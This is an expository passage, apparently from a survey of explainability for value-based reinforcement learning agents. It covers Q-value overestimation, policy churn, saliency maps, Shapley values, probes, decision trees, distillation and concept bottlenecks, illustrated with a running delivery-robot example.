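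*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared DQN's value estimates in Atari games with the discounted returns that the trained agents actually obtained. In the six games shown, the estimates ended up consistently too high. In two of them the excess was extreme, and the agent's score fell when the overestimation began. The paper's variant, Double DQN, picks the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. Its estimates were much closer to the actual returns.

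The target network is an older copy of the current one, so the two are likely to share some errors. *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trains two Q-functions that evaluate each other's choices. Across 57 Atari games, this method overestimated less than Double DQN and performed better overall. It worked both with two separate networks and with one network that had two sets of outputs. The scale of a learned Q-value therefore still depends on a detail of the training method that readers can't see from the value alone.

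### Errors that change the number and errors that change the action

Whether an error affects the agent's choice depends on the action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values in a state. At S the gap is 0.99, and different errors have different effects on it:

| Learned values at S | Q(S, road) | Q(S, bridge) | Greedy action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5.39 | 4.4 | road | 0.99 |
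| Both 100 too high | 105.39 | 104.4 | road | 0.99 |
| Road 3 too high | 8.39 | 4.4 | road | 3.99 |
| Road 0.6 too low, bridge 0.6 too high | 4.79 | 5.0 | bridge | 0.21 |

The same error of 100 in both values makes them useless as predictions of the return but doesn't affect a contrastive explanation of the choice. If only the road's value is 3 too high, the robot still makes the right choice, but a contrastive explanation would have to account for a gap four times its true size. Errors of 0.6 in opposite directions are enough to change the action. If no Q-value in a state is off by more than $e$ and the learned gap is larger than $2e$, the greedy action is the best one.

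An error that is harmless in one state can change the choice in another. The robot has only one action at B, so a value of 8 instead of 6 doesn't affect its choice there, but once the error reaches S through bootstrapping, the robot takes the bridge. Shaping can also raise the value of a whole state, but its extra rewards cancel the effect on earlier choices, while nothing cancels the effect of an error. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that overestimation would do no harm if it were uniform, but in practice it varies between states and actions, so bootstrapping spreads wrong information about which states are better. In the roulette experiment, the 170 bets were overvalued almost equally, but the value of walking away was 0, so the greedy agent would keep betting.

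### Policy churn

The greedy action can also change from one training update to the next. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) compared the greedy actions of the current network and the target network when the target network was exactly one update older, using states from the replay buffer. Over 15 Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, an agent with a larger network that has a memory.

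Greedy actions change during training far more often than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the measured figure was about one. At that rate, the greedy action in an average state would change about a million times over the ten million updates of a typical training run. Changes continued even after the score stopped improving. In Pong, where the agent played almost perfectly, each late update still changed about 5% of greedy actions.

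The researchers tested several possible causes:

- **Interchangeable actions.** Making all 18 actions available in every game, so that many had identical effects, hardly affected the churn. Most changes were not between equivalent actions.
- **Changing data.** The churn continued when they trained a good agent on data from a fixed policy.
- **Moving targets.** It also continued when they replaced the bootstrapped targets with observed returns.

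Churn fell sharply when they froze part of the network so that the remaining learning was linear, and it also fell with a method designed to widen the action gaps. They conclude that the most likely cause is noisy updates combined with a deep network in which each update can affect every state and action.

Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, give an approximate formula for this side effect. When the network trains on state $s$ and action $a$, its Q-value for another pair $\bar s, \bar a$ changes by roughly

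$$\alpha\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar s,\bar a)^\top\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)\;\delta(s,a),$$

where δ is the target minus the current value and each gradient lists how strongly every weight affects a Q-value. For two different entries in a table, the product of the gradients is zero, but in a network it usually isn't. The side effects also accumulate, because the changed values enter later targets.

To limit them, Tang and Berseth draw a second batch of records at each update and penalise changes to the network's Q-values on that batch. With Double DQN on simplified Atari games, this reduced the changes in both values and greedy actions, and the agents learned faster and scored higher. Schaul and colleagues also found that churn helps an agent explore, but that the agent needs far less of it than training produces. Their Double DQN agents learned well in many games without any random actions, but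 performance collapsed in most games when the researchers also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour. Most of the benefit remained, however, when the network that chose the actions was refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates.

### Explaining a single checkpoint

Most explanation methods work on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's weights at one point in training, so the Q-values they explain are fixed. If that checkpoint controls the robot, an explanation can correctly describe why the robot takes the road. But the preference for the road may not be a stable result of training. If the road's learned Q-value is 0.02 higher than the bridge's and a typical update moves each value by 0.1, the bridge could easily have the higher Q-value at the next checkpoint, and the same method would then explain the opposite choice.

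Comparing several neighbouring checkpoints would show whether a preference is stable. A preference that appears in all of them needs an explanation in terms of the task, whereas one that keeps reversing may only reflect when the engineer saved the weights. The 9% figure is an average over states and does not give the risk for any particular one. A choice with a large gap between the actions' Q-values, such as avoiding an immediate crash, may stay the same through thousands of updates.

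Separate training runs can also differ, even when they earn similar returns. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) relate this to differences between the runs' Q-functions. They study agents that choose actions at random with probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where the temperature α (not the learning rate here) controls how random the choice is. Suppose one run values the road at 5.0 and the bridge at 4.8, and another has the two values reversed. Greedy robots from the two runs would always choose differently. With α = 1, one would take the road 55% of the time and the other 45%. Hussing and colleagues prove that the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two such policies differ in a state, is at most $2D/\alpha$, where $D$ is the largest difference between their Q-values for the same action there.

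Their method, QED, therefore raises the temperature where the Q-values are uncertain. A single run has no access to the Q-values of other runs, so QED trains two Q-functions within the run and uses their disagreement as a substitute for disagreement between runs. On 18 simulated control tasks, it reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100 without lowering performance, although the agents needed somewhat more experience. A high temperature makes the robot's choices harder to explain, because part of the answer to "why the road?" is that the robot picked it by chance. Agreement between runs also does not show that their Q-values are accurate, since runs trained in the same way can share the same bias.

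## Tracing a Q-value to the input and to the network's internal features

In a saved checkpoint, the calculation from the input to each Q-value is fixed. Some post hoc methods alter the input and measure how the Q-value changes. Others study the activations, the numbers that the network's hidden layers compute.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps by blurring one small region of the screen at a time. A grey square would also hide the region, but it would add a new colour and new edges to which the network might react. For a frame $I$ and a pixel $(i,j)$, the altered frame is

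$$I' = I \odot (1 - M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}.$$

Here $A$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, $M_{ij}$ is a mask that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades out around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The saliency of the region is half the squared change in the network's output:

$$S_V = \tfrac12\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2.$$

Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives the map. Squaring removes the sign, so the map does not show whether a region raises or lowers the value.

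These experiments used actor-critic agents, whose network has separate outputs for the state value and the policy. Greydanus and colleagues made a map for each, and the two often looked very different. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, a trained agent's policy map centred on the ball and paddle, while its value map centred on the corner where the agent would break through the wall.

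They also tried the method on agents whose weakness they already knew. They trained these agents to imitate an expert, with the expert's next move encoded in pixels added to the screen. Control agents saw random pixels there instead. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games.

A region of the input can affect the value without affecting the choice of action. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but taking it off the board changes the value of every move, so earlier methods marked it as important.

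Their own method, SARFA, starts by turning the Q-values into relative preferences:

$$P(s,a) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{b}\exp Q(s,b)}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a),$$

where $\hat a$ is the chosen action and $s'$ is the state with one feature removed. If the removal changes all Q-values equally, Δp is 0. SARFA then compares the preferences among the remaining actions before and after the removal. The KL divergence $D$ between them gives a factor $K = 1/(1+D)$, which is small if the feature mainly rearranges the other actions. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low:

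$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot sees state S through a camera. Blurring the parcel lowers both Q-values by 3, and blurring a patch of ice on the bridge raises the bridge's Q-value to 6.2. The bridge is the only action besides the road, so $K$ is 1.

| Blurred region | Q(S, road) | Q(S, bridge) | Value saliency $S_V$ | Drop in Q(S, road) | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
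| None | 5.39 | 4.4 | – | – | – |
| Parcel | 2.39 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Ice | 5.39 | 6.2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.59 |

The robot avoids the bridge because of the ice, and only SARFA ranks the ice above the parcel. One of the earlier methods mapped the drop in the road's Q-value, and such a map would not show the ice at all.

SARFA's scores still depend on the scale of the rewards, as Q-values do. Doubling every reward would raise the score of the ice from 0.59 to 0.83. The factor $K$ can also suppress information a person wants. In the chess position, removing a black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive, and SARFA treats the pawn as irrelevant to the move that Stockfish chose. Someone who asks why Stockfish did not play the other move would need to know about the pawn.

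To compare the methods, Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA matched the majority's choices better than the two earlier methods. This suggests that its maps resemble a good player's explanation of the move, but Stockfish may have arrived at the move differently.

### Testing claims drawn from the maps

People often use saliency maps to support claims about what an agent has learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

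Atrey and colleagues tested three claims of their own using a version of the Atari games in which they could move objects and have the game draw the new screen. Blurring the pixels instead creates an image that the game could never produce, so the network's response to it may mean little.

In Breakout, a gap in the bricks often stands out on the saliency map, but experiments cast doubt on the popular explanation that the agent has learned to aim at such gaps. If it had, the gap should stand out wherever it is. Instead, when the bricks were shifted sideways, the gap became less salient on the left and more salient on the right. Mirroring the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, did not preserve the pattern either.

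The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score as a guide. The researchers froze the score, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down. The agent's rewards changed in every case, mostly because it died early, but the saliency of the score stayed nearly the same. Enemies close to the player had also seemed more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent had learned to watch for them. But over 1,000 frames, an enemy's distance was hardly related to its saliency, and moving the enemies made almost no difference.

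Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses with experiments. Their results do not show that the maps misrepresent the network. The displayed score did affect the agent's play, as its saliency suggested, but the map could not show what the agent used the score for. The study tested only three claims on one type of agent, too few to estimate how often such claims fail.

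### Shapley values

Testing one feature at a time can also hide a feature that matters. If two sensors both report the ice, removing either one alone may leave the Q-values unchanged, and both will look irrelevant. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, deal with this by testing each feature in combination with every subset of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

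$F$ is the set of all features, and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in $C$ are known. If we reveal the features one by one in a random order, the Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output when we reveal it. The Shapley values of all features sum to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the output when all features are known and the output when none are.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier work often left unclear which output it was explaining. They distinguish three:

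- The prediction is the agent's or an observer's estimate of the return. If some features are unknown, $v(C)$ is the average estimate over all states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
- The behaviour is the probability of an action, averaged in the same way.
- The outcome is the return that the agent would really obtain if it had to act on the known features alone whenever it was in this state, with full information everywhere else.

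The same three researchers had introduced the attribution of performance, which corresponds to the outcome, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023).

A small example shows how far the three can diverge. A vehicle finds its way by road signs that give a direction and a distance. The first sign points right and gives 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The vehicle follows the arrows. Each move costs 1, arriving pays 10, and there is no discounting, so the two junctions have values of 8 and 9. A left turn at the first junction would have led to the destination just as quickly. At that junction, Beechey and colleagues obtain the following values:

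| Output | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither known | Shapley value of direction | Shapley value of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Either feature is enough to identify the junction. Adding the direction first changes the prediction by −0.5, and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.25.

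The arrow therefore makes the vehicle turn right, lowers the predicted return, and has no effect on the return obtained. It lowers the prediction because the vehicle only sees a right arrow when it is far from its destination. Anyone who used the prediction's Shapley values to explain the turn would wrongly conclude that the arrow was a reason not to turn right.

Tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent is an even starker example, because every game ends in a draw. The predicted return is 0 in every state, so every square has a Shapley value of 0 for the prediction. Yet when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the agent would lose if it didn't block, and the opponent's two squares have the highest Shapley values for the outcome. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) similarly argues that methods for finding the features needed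 to reproduce an agent's action explain the neural network more than the reinforcement learning agent.

On its usual route, the delivery robot visits S, R1 and R2 equally often, and their average value is 7.16. If its location is the only feature, the Shapley value of being at S is 5.39 − 7.16 = −1.77. This explanation of V(S) compares S with other places along the road and does not involve the bridge, so it would not answer "why not the bridge?", which requires comparing two actions at S.

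The results also depend on how unknown features are defined. Averaging over matching states gives the distance half the credit for the right turn, even if the vehicle's program doesn't use it, because the distance shows which junction the vehicle is at. Replacing unknown features with independent random draws would give no credit to a feature the program doesn't use, but it would also require running the program on impossible signs, such as a right arrow with 2 miles.

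Computing exact Shapley values for $n$ features requires considering all $2^n$ subsets, which is about 69 billion for 36 features. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to estimate the values directly. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight features, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged in a version with 36 features, but the exact values required too much computation, so the accuracy of those estimates is unknown.

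The estimates also have to stay accurate while the agent is still learning. When the explaining networks received only one or two updates per agent update, their error rose sharply as the policy changed. With ten or more updates, the error stayed fairly low.

### Clusters of activations

None of these methods requires access to the network's internal features. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, studied the last hidden layer of DQN, which represents each game state as 512 numbers. They recorded these numbers for 120,000 states per game and plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar records close together. They coloured the resulting map by estimated value and by hand-defined features, such as the position of the ball.

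In Breakout, the states formed groups that matched stages of play. In some groups, the agent was digging a tunnel on the left side of the wall, and the estimated value rose as fewer bricks remained in the way. A separate group contained states in which a bug in the game let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high values as states with a finished tunnel, though they looked different on the screen.

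The maps also revealed mistakes in the value estimates. In Pacman, states with a visible bonus box worth 100 points had lower estimated values, which Zahavy and colleagues attribute to reward clipping. In the submarine game Seaquest, having a rescued diver on board did not raise the estimated value, although the agent needs divers to earn the largest rewards.

Some of this grouping would appear in any DQN. Its Q-values are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so states with nearly the same activations must have nearly the same Q-values. If a group of states shares a low oxygen level, the map does not show whether the network uses the oxygen level or something that usually accompanies it. Zahavy and colleagues also tried to interpret individual states with saliency maps, and concluded from one that the agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues cite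 this conclusion as a claim that no experiment could refute.

### Features that a value function uses

*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the agent's value function estimates the probability of completing the level, with a small discount for delay. The researchers first generated images that strongly activate individual neurons, to find out what each neuron responds to. This method works well for networks that classify photographs, but here it produced only shapeless clouds of colour.

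They had more success with screens from the game itself. They looked for combinations of neurons that tend to be active together in the third of the network's five convolutional layers. For each combination, they collected the parts of the screens where it was most active. Many combinations corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws or the edges of platforms. They could then calculate how much each combination raised or lowered the estimated value.

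This explained some sudden errors. In one frame, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching player for a buzzsaw.

To test whether the agent really relied on these features, the researchers edited the weights to make it blind to one kind of object. They tested each version on 10,000 levels and counted the failures by cause:

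| Agent | Buzzsaws | Left-moving enemies | Right-moving enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore left-moving enemies | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |

Each edit mainly affected the intended object. (Enemies can turn around, which may explain the increase in the last column.) But the edits only partly blinded the agent. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32.2% of levels because of them, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in ways the researchers had not found. The test measured the agent's actions rather than its value estimates, which come from a different output of the same network.

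The features were much harder to interpret when the agent had trained on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly during a level, as if it had memorised how many steps were left, and the features behind this rise responded to irrelevant background objects. The researchers suspect that interpretable features need varied training data, but they call this hypothesis "highly unproven".

### Decoding a feature and showing that the value depends on it

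A probe is a simple model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. If a probe can accurately predict from the activations whether there is ice on the bridge, the network has kept that information, but its Q-values may not depend on it.

The last hidden layer of a DQN makes the difference easy to see. If $h$ is the list of its activations, then

$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot h + b_a.$$

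Suppose the activations shift in a direction $u$ when there is ice. Adding $\delta u$ to the activations changes the Q-value by $\delta\, w_a\cdot u$. If $w_a \cdot u = 0$ for both actions, the ice has no effect on either Q-value, even if the probe is always right. If $w_a \cdot u$ is the same non-zero number for both, the ice affects the values but not the choice. One has to change the activations and measure the result, as in the CoinRun edits, to find out which case holds. In a concept bottleneck, the designer instead makes the output depend on named features.

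A sparse autoencoder can find a network's internal features without a list of properties to look for. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Llama 3 70B, a language model that can solve simple reinforcement learning tasks from examples in its prompt. They found features that closely match temporal-difference errors, even though the model had only learned to predict the next piece of text.

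A temporal-difference error is the target minus the old estimate in an update such as Q-learning's. On the delivery robot's second trip by road, the error at S was −1.45 − (−0.5) = −0.95. A feature that matches such errors could be a by-product of some other computation, so Demircan and colleagues intervened on the features and found that they causally affect the model's computation of both the errors and the Q-values. But someone who read an error of −0.95 from the activations would know only that the move had turned out worse than estimated, and not which of many possible events had caused it.

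### Why the expected future stays hidden

In CoinRun, a drop in value caused by a buzzsaw is easy to interpret because the value represents only the chance of reaching the coin. In the bridge example, different outcomes can lower the Q-value by the same amount. Blurring the ice raised it by 1.8, which is how much the risk of a fall lowers it, but a guaranteed toll of 2 on the second move would also lower it by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The saliency map would look the same if the robot had learned that ice means a toll, so a person who sees the ice highlighted has to guess what the robot expects to happen there.

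The activations may not settle the question. The same network could give correct Q-values for both actions at S in the original world and in the one where the road can also lead to B and a fall. Given the same camera image, it would produce the same saliency map and activations in both worlds, so no probe could use them to determine whether the road was safe. Q-learning only requires the network to predict the total, though a network might also learn a separate prediction of the fall, which a probe could then find.

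## Readable models with named states and actions

Searching a trained network for recognisable features may turn up nothing useful. A designer can instead build the agent, or a copy of it, from parts that already have names, such as questions about the state, labelled concepts or subtasks. Someone has to choose these names, and explanations can use only those.

### A tree that grows when the policy improves

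A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the state and ends in a leaf. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) trains such a tree directly by Q-learning. Each leaf stores one Q-value per action, shared by all the states that reach it.

The tree starts as a single leaf. For each question that could split a leaf in two, the agent also keeps trial Q-values for the two sides, and a record of how often it visits each. The expected gain from a split is

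$$\Delta Q = v\Big[p_1\big(\max_{a}Q_1(a) - Q(a_t)\big) + p_2\big(\max_{a}Q_2(a) - Q(a_t)\big)\Big].$$

Here $v$ measures how often the agent reaches the leaf, $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how often it would visit each side, and $Q(a_t)$ is the leaf's current value for the action just taken. The leaf splits only if the gain exceeds a threshold, which falls slightly with every step without a split and resets to its starting level after a split.

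Suppose the bridge in the delivery problem is icy on half of all days. On dry days a fall carries no penalty, so the bridge is worth 6.2 instead of 4.4. A single leaf for S averages these values to 5.3, so the robot always takes the road, which is worth 5.39. Splitting the leaf by whether the bridge is icy would gain nothing on icy days, when the road is still the better choice, and 6.2 − 5.39 = 0.81 on dry days, for an average gain of 0.405. If the threshold for splitting is lower than 0.405, the leaf splits, and the robot takes the road on icy days and the bridge on dry days.

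Suppose that half of the parcels are urgent, which adds 2 to both Q-values, and that the other half are not, which subtracts 2 from both. Splitting the leaf by urgency would not change the robot's choice, so the expected gain is 0 and the leaf is not split. The leaf gives the road a value of 5.39, but the true value is 7.39 for urgent parcels and 3.39 for the others. The tree is therefore a readable and correct policy, but its value estimates are off by 2 for every parcel.

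Roth and colleagues compared their method, Conservative Q-Improvement, with the older Pyeatt method, which splits a leaf when the history of its Q-values seems to mix two distributions. Both were tested on steering a simulated robot around obstacles to a goal. Over ten trials, the Pyeatt method produced trees averaging 194 nodes and a reward of −75.7 per episode. Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for reward, used 20 nodes and reached −18.6. Tuned for size, it used 7 nodes and reached −27.2, though the average would have been about −18.8 without one failed trial. When the researchers forced the Pyeatt method to produce trees of about 20 nodes, its reward fell below −100.

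They assume that smaller trees are easier to understand, and cite chess experts who struggled to follow the complex tree that an early program produced as an explanation. The assumption is plausible, but *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out that they did not test it on people.

### A mimic in place of the target network

*XDQN* (Kontogiannis and Vouros, 2023) keeps DQN's network and trains a second model, the mimic, to copy its Q-values. The mimic also replaces the target network in DQN's training target.

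At regular intervals, a new mimic learns to reproduce the network's current Q-values on recent records from the replay buffer. The mimic then supplies the targets from which the network learns, so it influences the agent, unlike an ordinary post hoc copy. After training, an engineer can discard the network and let the mimic choose the actions. The earlier mimics also show how the Q-function changed during training.

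Kontogiannis and Vouros tested XDQN on three busy days in Spanish airspace in July 2019. Each of the more than 6,500 flights was an agent that could delay its take-off. The aim was to remove hotspots, which are parts of the airspace with more flights than they can handle, without causing long delays.

| Day | Hotspots at the start | Hotspots left, DQN | Hotspots left, XDQN | Mean delay, DQN (min) | Mean delay, XDQN (min) | Mimic and network agree |
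|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 100 | 38.4 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 88% |
| 8 July | 79 | 4.6 | 6.0 | 11.4 | 11.7 | 82% |
| 14 July | 92 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 | 13.5 | 91% |

XDQN scored slightly worse than DQN on the first two days and clearly worse on the third. By the paper's definition, these scores measure the network trained on the mimic's targets. They show that the mimic did little harm to training, but they don't measure how well the mimic would direct traffic on its own.

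The Q-values were around 200, and the mimic's were off by between 0.2 and 2.1 on average, depending on the action. Errors of about 1% or less were still enough for the mimic to choose a different action in 9% to 18% of cases, which suggests that the action gaps were small.

The mimic is also hard to read. It adds up the outputs of many trees, each up to 45 levels deep, and Kontogiannis and Vouros concede that this structure is very difficult to explain. They instead calculate how much each of the 81 input features contributes to a Q-value. In one state, the feature that contributed most to a delay was the location of the flight's last hotspot. Like a saliency map, these contributions don't show which future events the Q-value depends on. Kontogiannis and Vouros also tried simpler trees with a linear formula in each leaf, but that method failed completely.

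### Distilling a policy into trees and formulas

Distillation trains a simple model to imitate a trained agent. Two methods from 2026 distil only the policy. This is easier than distilling the Q-function because the simple model has to match the agent's choices but not its predictions.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, let a trained agent play 1,000 episodes, recorded its states and actions, and fitted three kinds of model to the records:

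- a decision tree
- logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and turns these sums into probabilities
- linear regression, which computes a single weighted sum and rounds it to the number of an action

They also calculated Shapley values to describe the features, but did not use them to fit the models.

In the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, the trees scored about as high as the DQN agents they copied, and as the agents trained with PPO, a method that learns a policy directly. Linear regression did much worse because it treats the action numbers as quantities, although the numbering is arbitrary. In one MsPacman state, its formula gave 6.76, which it rounded to action 7. In RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, its score fell to almost zero.

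The Atari trees are easy to follow but hard to understand. Each branch tests a condition such as "F13 is at most 0.81", where F13 is one of 16 features that a neural network extracted from the screen. Nobody has given F13 a meaning, so a person can trace the path to an action without learning whether the action had anything to do with a ghost. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the features are physical quantities. The tree for the PPO agent first tests vertical velocity and then, if the craft is descending, its rotation. However, Qian and colleagues print the trees with only three levels, while the scores they report are for the full trees.

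The copies of the LunarLander DQN agent show that a copy can match an agent's actions more often than another copy does and still score worse. The tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return, while logistic regression agreed with the agent in 73% of states and earned 198% of its return. Qian and colleagues therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one. That makes sense if the copy is meant to replace the agent. But a copy that earns twice the agent's return is suspect as an explanation of the agent, because it must act differently in states that affect the return.

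Agreement also counts every mismatch equally, although some cost far more than others. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, use the agent's own Q-function to find the costly ones. Their copy divides the states into cells. Each cell has a centre, every state belongs to the nearest centre, and a linear formula in each cell gives the action. The copy starts with one cell and repeats these steps:

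1. Fit each cell's formula to the agent's recorded actions.
2. Find the states in the cell that are not too close to its centre.
3. Look up the agent's Q-value for the action that the formula would take in each of these states.
4. Group the states with the lowest values into clusters, and make the centre of each cluster the centre of a new cell.

Over 20 runs per task, they compared this with adding new cells at random:

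| Task | Return of the original agent | Return, cells placed by Q-value | Return, cells placed at random | Cells by Q-value | Cells at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

Using the Q-values produced much smaller models with similar returns, except in BipedalWalker, where both copies were much worse than the original agent. But a low Q-value can mean either that the copy's action is bad or that the state is bad whatever the agent does. In the delivery problem, B is worth 6 and R2 is worth 9, so this rule would refine the copy at B first, although the robot has no choice to make in either state. Comparing the Q-values of the copy's action and the agent's action would avoid this problem.

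Small copies can be quite informative. In MountainCar, a car has to swing back and forth to climb out of a valley. One run needed only three formulas, and the one for the middle of the valley sets the force to

$$F = -1.846\,x + 39.945\,v - 1.567,$$

where $x$ is the position and $v$ the velocity. At $x = -0.6$, a car at rest gets a force of −0.46 and backs up the left slope. If it passes the same point moving right at 0.02, the force is +0.34 and speeds it up. A person can work out from the formula what the car would do in situations that never occurred in the records.

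This becomes impractical as the models grow. BipedalWalker has 24 state variables and four joints to control, so each cell has 100 weights and constants, and a model with 117 cells has 11,700. Deproost and colleagues also acknowledge that the boundaries between cells may be too complex to offer any insight.

Even a short, faithful copy explains only the policy. "If there is ice, take the road" is a readable rule for the delivery robot, but it doesn't include the Q-values or the reason for avoiding ice. A readable tree for the Q-function would add the values, but each leaf would still hold a single number, such as 4.4.

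### Concepts that the network has to predict

Trees need named inputs, which a camera does not provide. A concept bottleneck lets a neural network process the image but makes it express what it has found in terms that people chose. One part of the network, $g$, predicts concepts such as "ice on the bridge", and another part, $f$, chooses the action from these predictions alone:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s)).$$

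In a value-based agent, $f$ would output a Q-value for each action instead. The usual training objective combines two losses,

$$L = L_{RL} + \lambda L_C,$$

where $L_{RL}$ is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, $L_C$ measures how far the predicted concepts are from their labels, and λ sets the weight of the labels. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses squared error for numerical concepts and log loss for yes-or-no concepts, and stores the concepts in the replay buffer with the usual records.

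This requires labels for every state the agent meets in training, which can be millions. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number in three ways. First, it alternates between training $g$ on labelled states and training $f$ on rewards, and spreads the labels over several rounds, because a better policy reaches states that the early policy never reached. Second, it keeps only a random sample of the visited states, since consecutive states are almost identical. Third, it trains several concept predictors and requests labels for the states on which they disagree most. If three out of five predictors detect ice and two do not, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

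They tested the method on five tasks with image input, using between 4 and 12 concepts per task, such as the positions of objects. They needed labels for at most 500 states in three of the tasks and at most 5,000 in Boxing and Pong, and report no loss of performance compared with an agent that received the true concepts directly. This shows that few labels are enough to learn the concepts, but not that the list of concepts is good enough for the task. That limitation hardly matters in Pong, at least, because the agent given the true concepts already had the maximum score of 21.

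The labelling was also easier than it would be in practice. Ye and colleagues assumed perfect human annotators and took the labels from the source code or by decoding the game's memory. They also tried GPT-4o, a model that can interpret images, as the annotator, and it worked well in some tasks but made mistakes in others.

Incorrect labels change what a concept means. If the annotators also mark wet stone as ice, the network learns to predict "ice or wet stone", and on a rainy day the robot's explanation will include ice that isn't there. If the list has no concept for ice, the robot cannot treat icy and dry days differently. It would always take the road if half the days were icy. If 40% of days were icy, the bridge's average value would be 0.6 × 6.2 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 5.48, so the robot would take the bridge even on icy days.

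The network may, however, encode the missing concept in its output for another one. Suppose the list contains "parcel on board", which is always true at S. The network could output 0.99 for this concept on dry days and 0.91 on icy days. Both round to "yes", so the concept looks accurate, but $f$ can learn to take the bridge only when the output is above 0.95. Researchers call this leakage, because information that nobody labelled passes through the bottleneck. The log loss on icy days rises only from 0.01 to 0.09, while the robot's average return rises by 0.405. Training on the combined loss favours leakage whenever the benefit outweighs λ times the increase in log loss. An explanation based on the concepts would then attribute the robot's choice of the road to the parcel rather than the ice.

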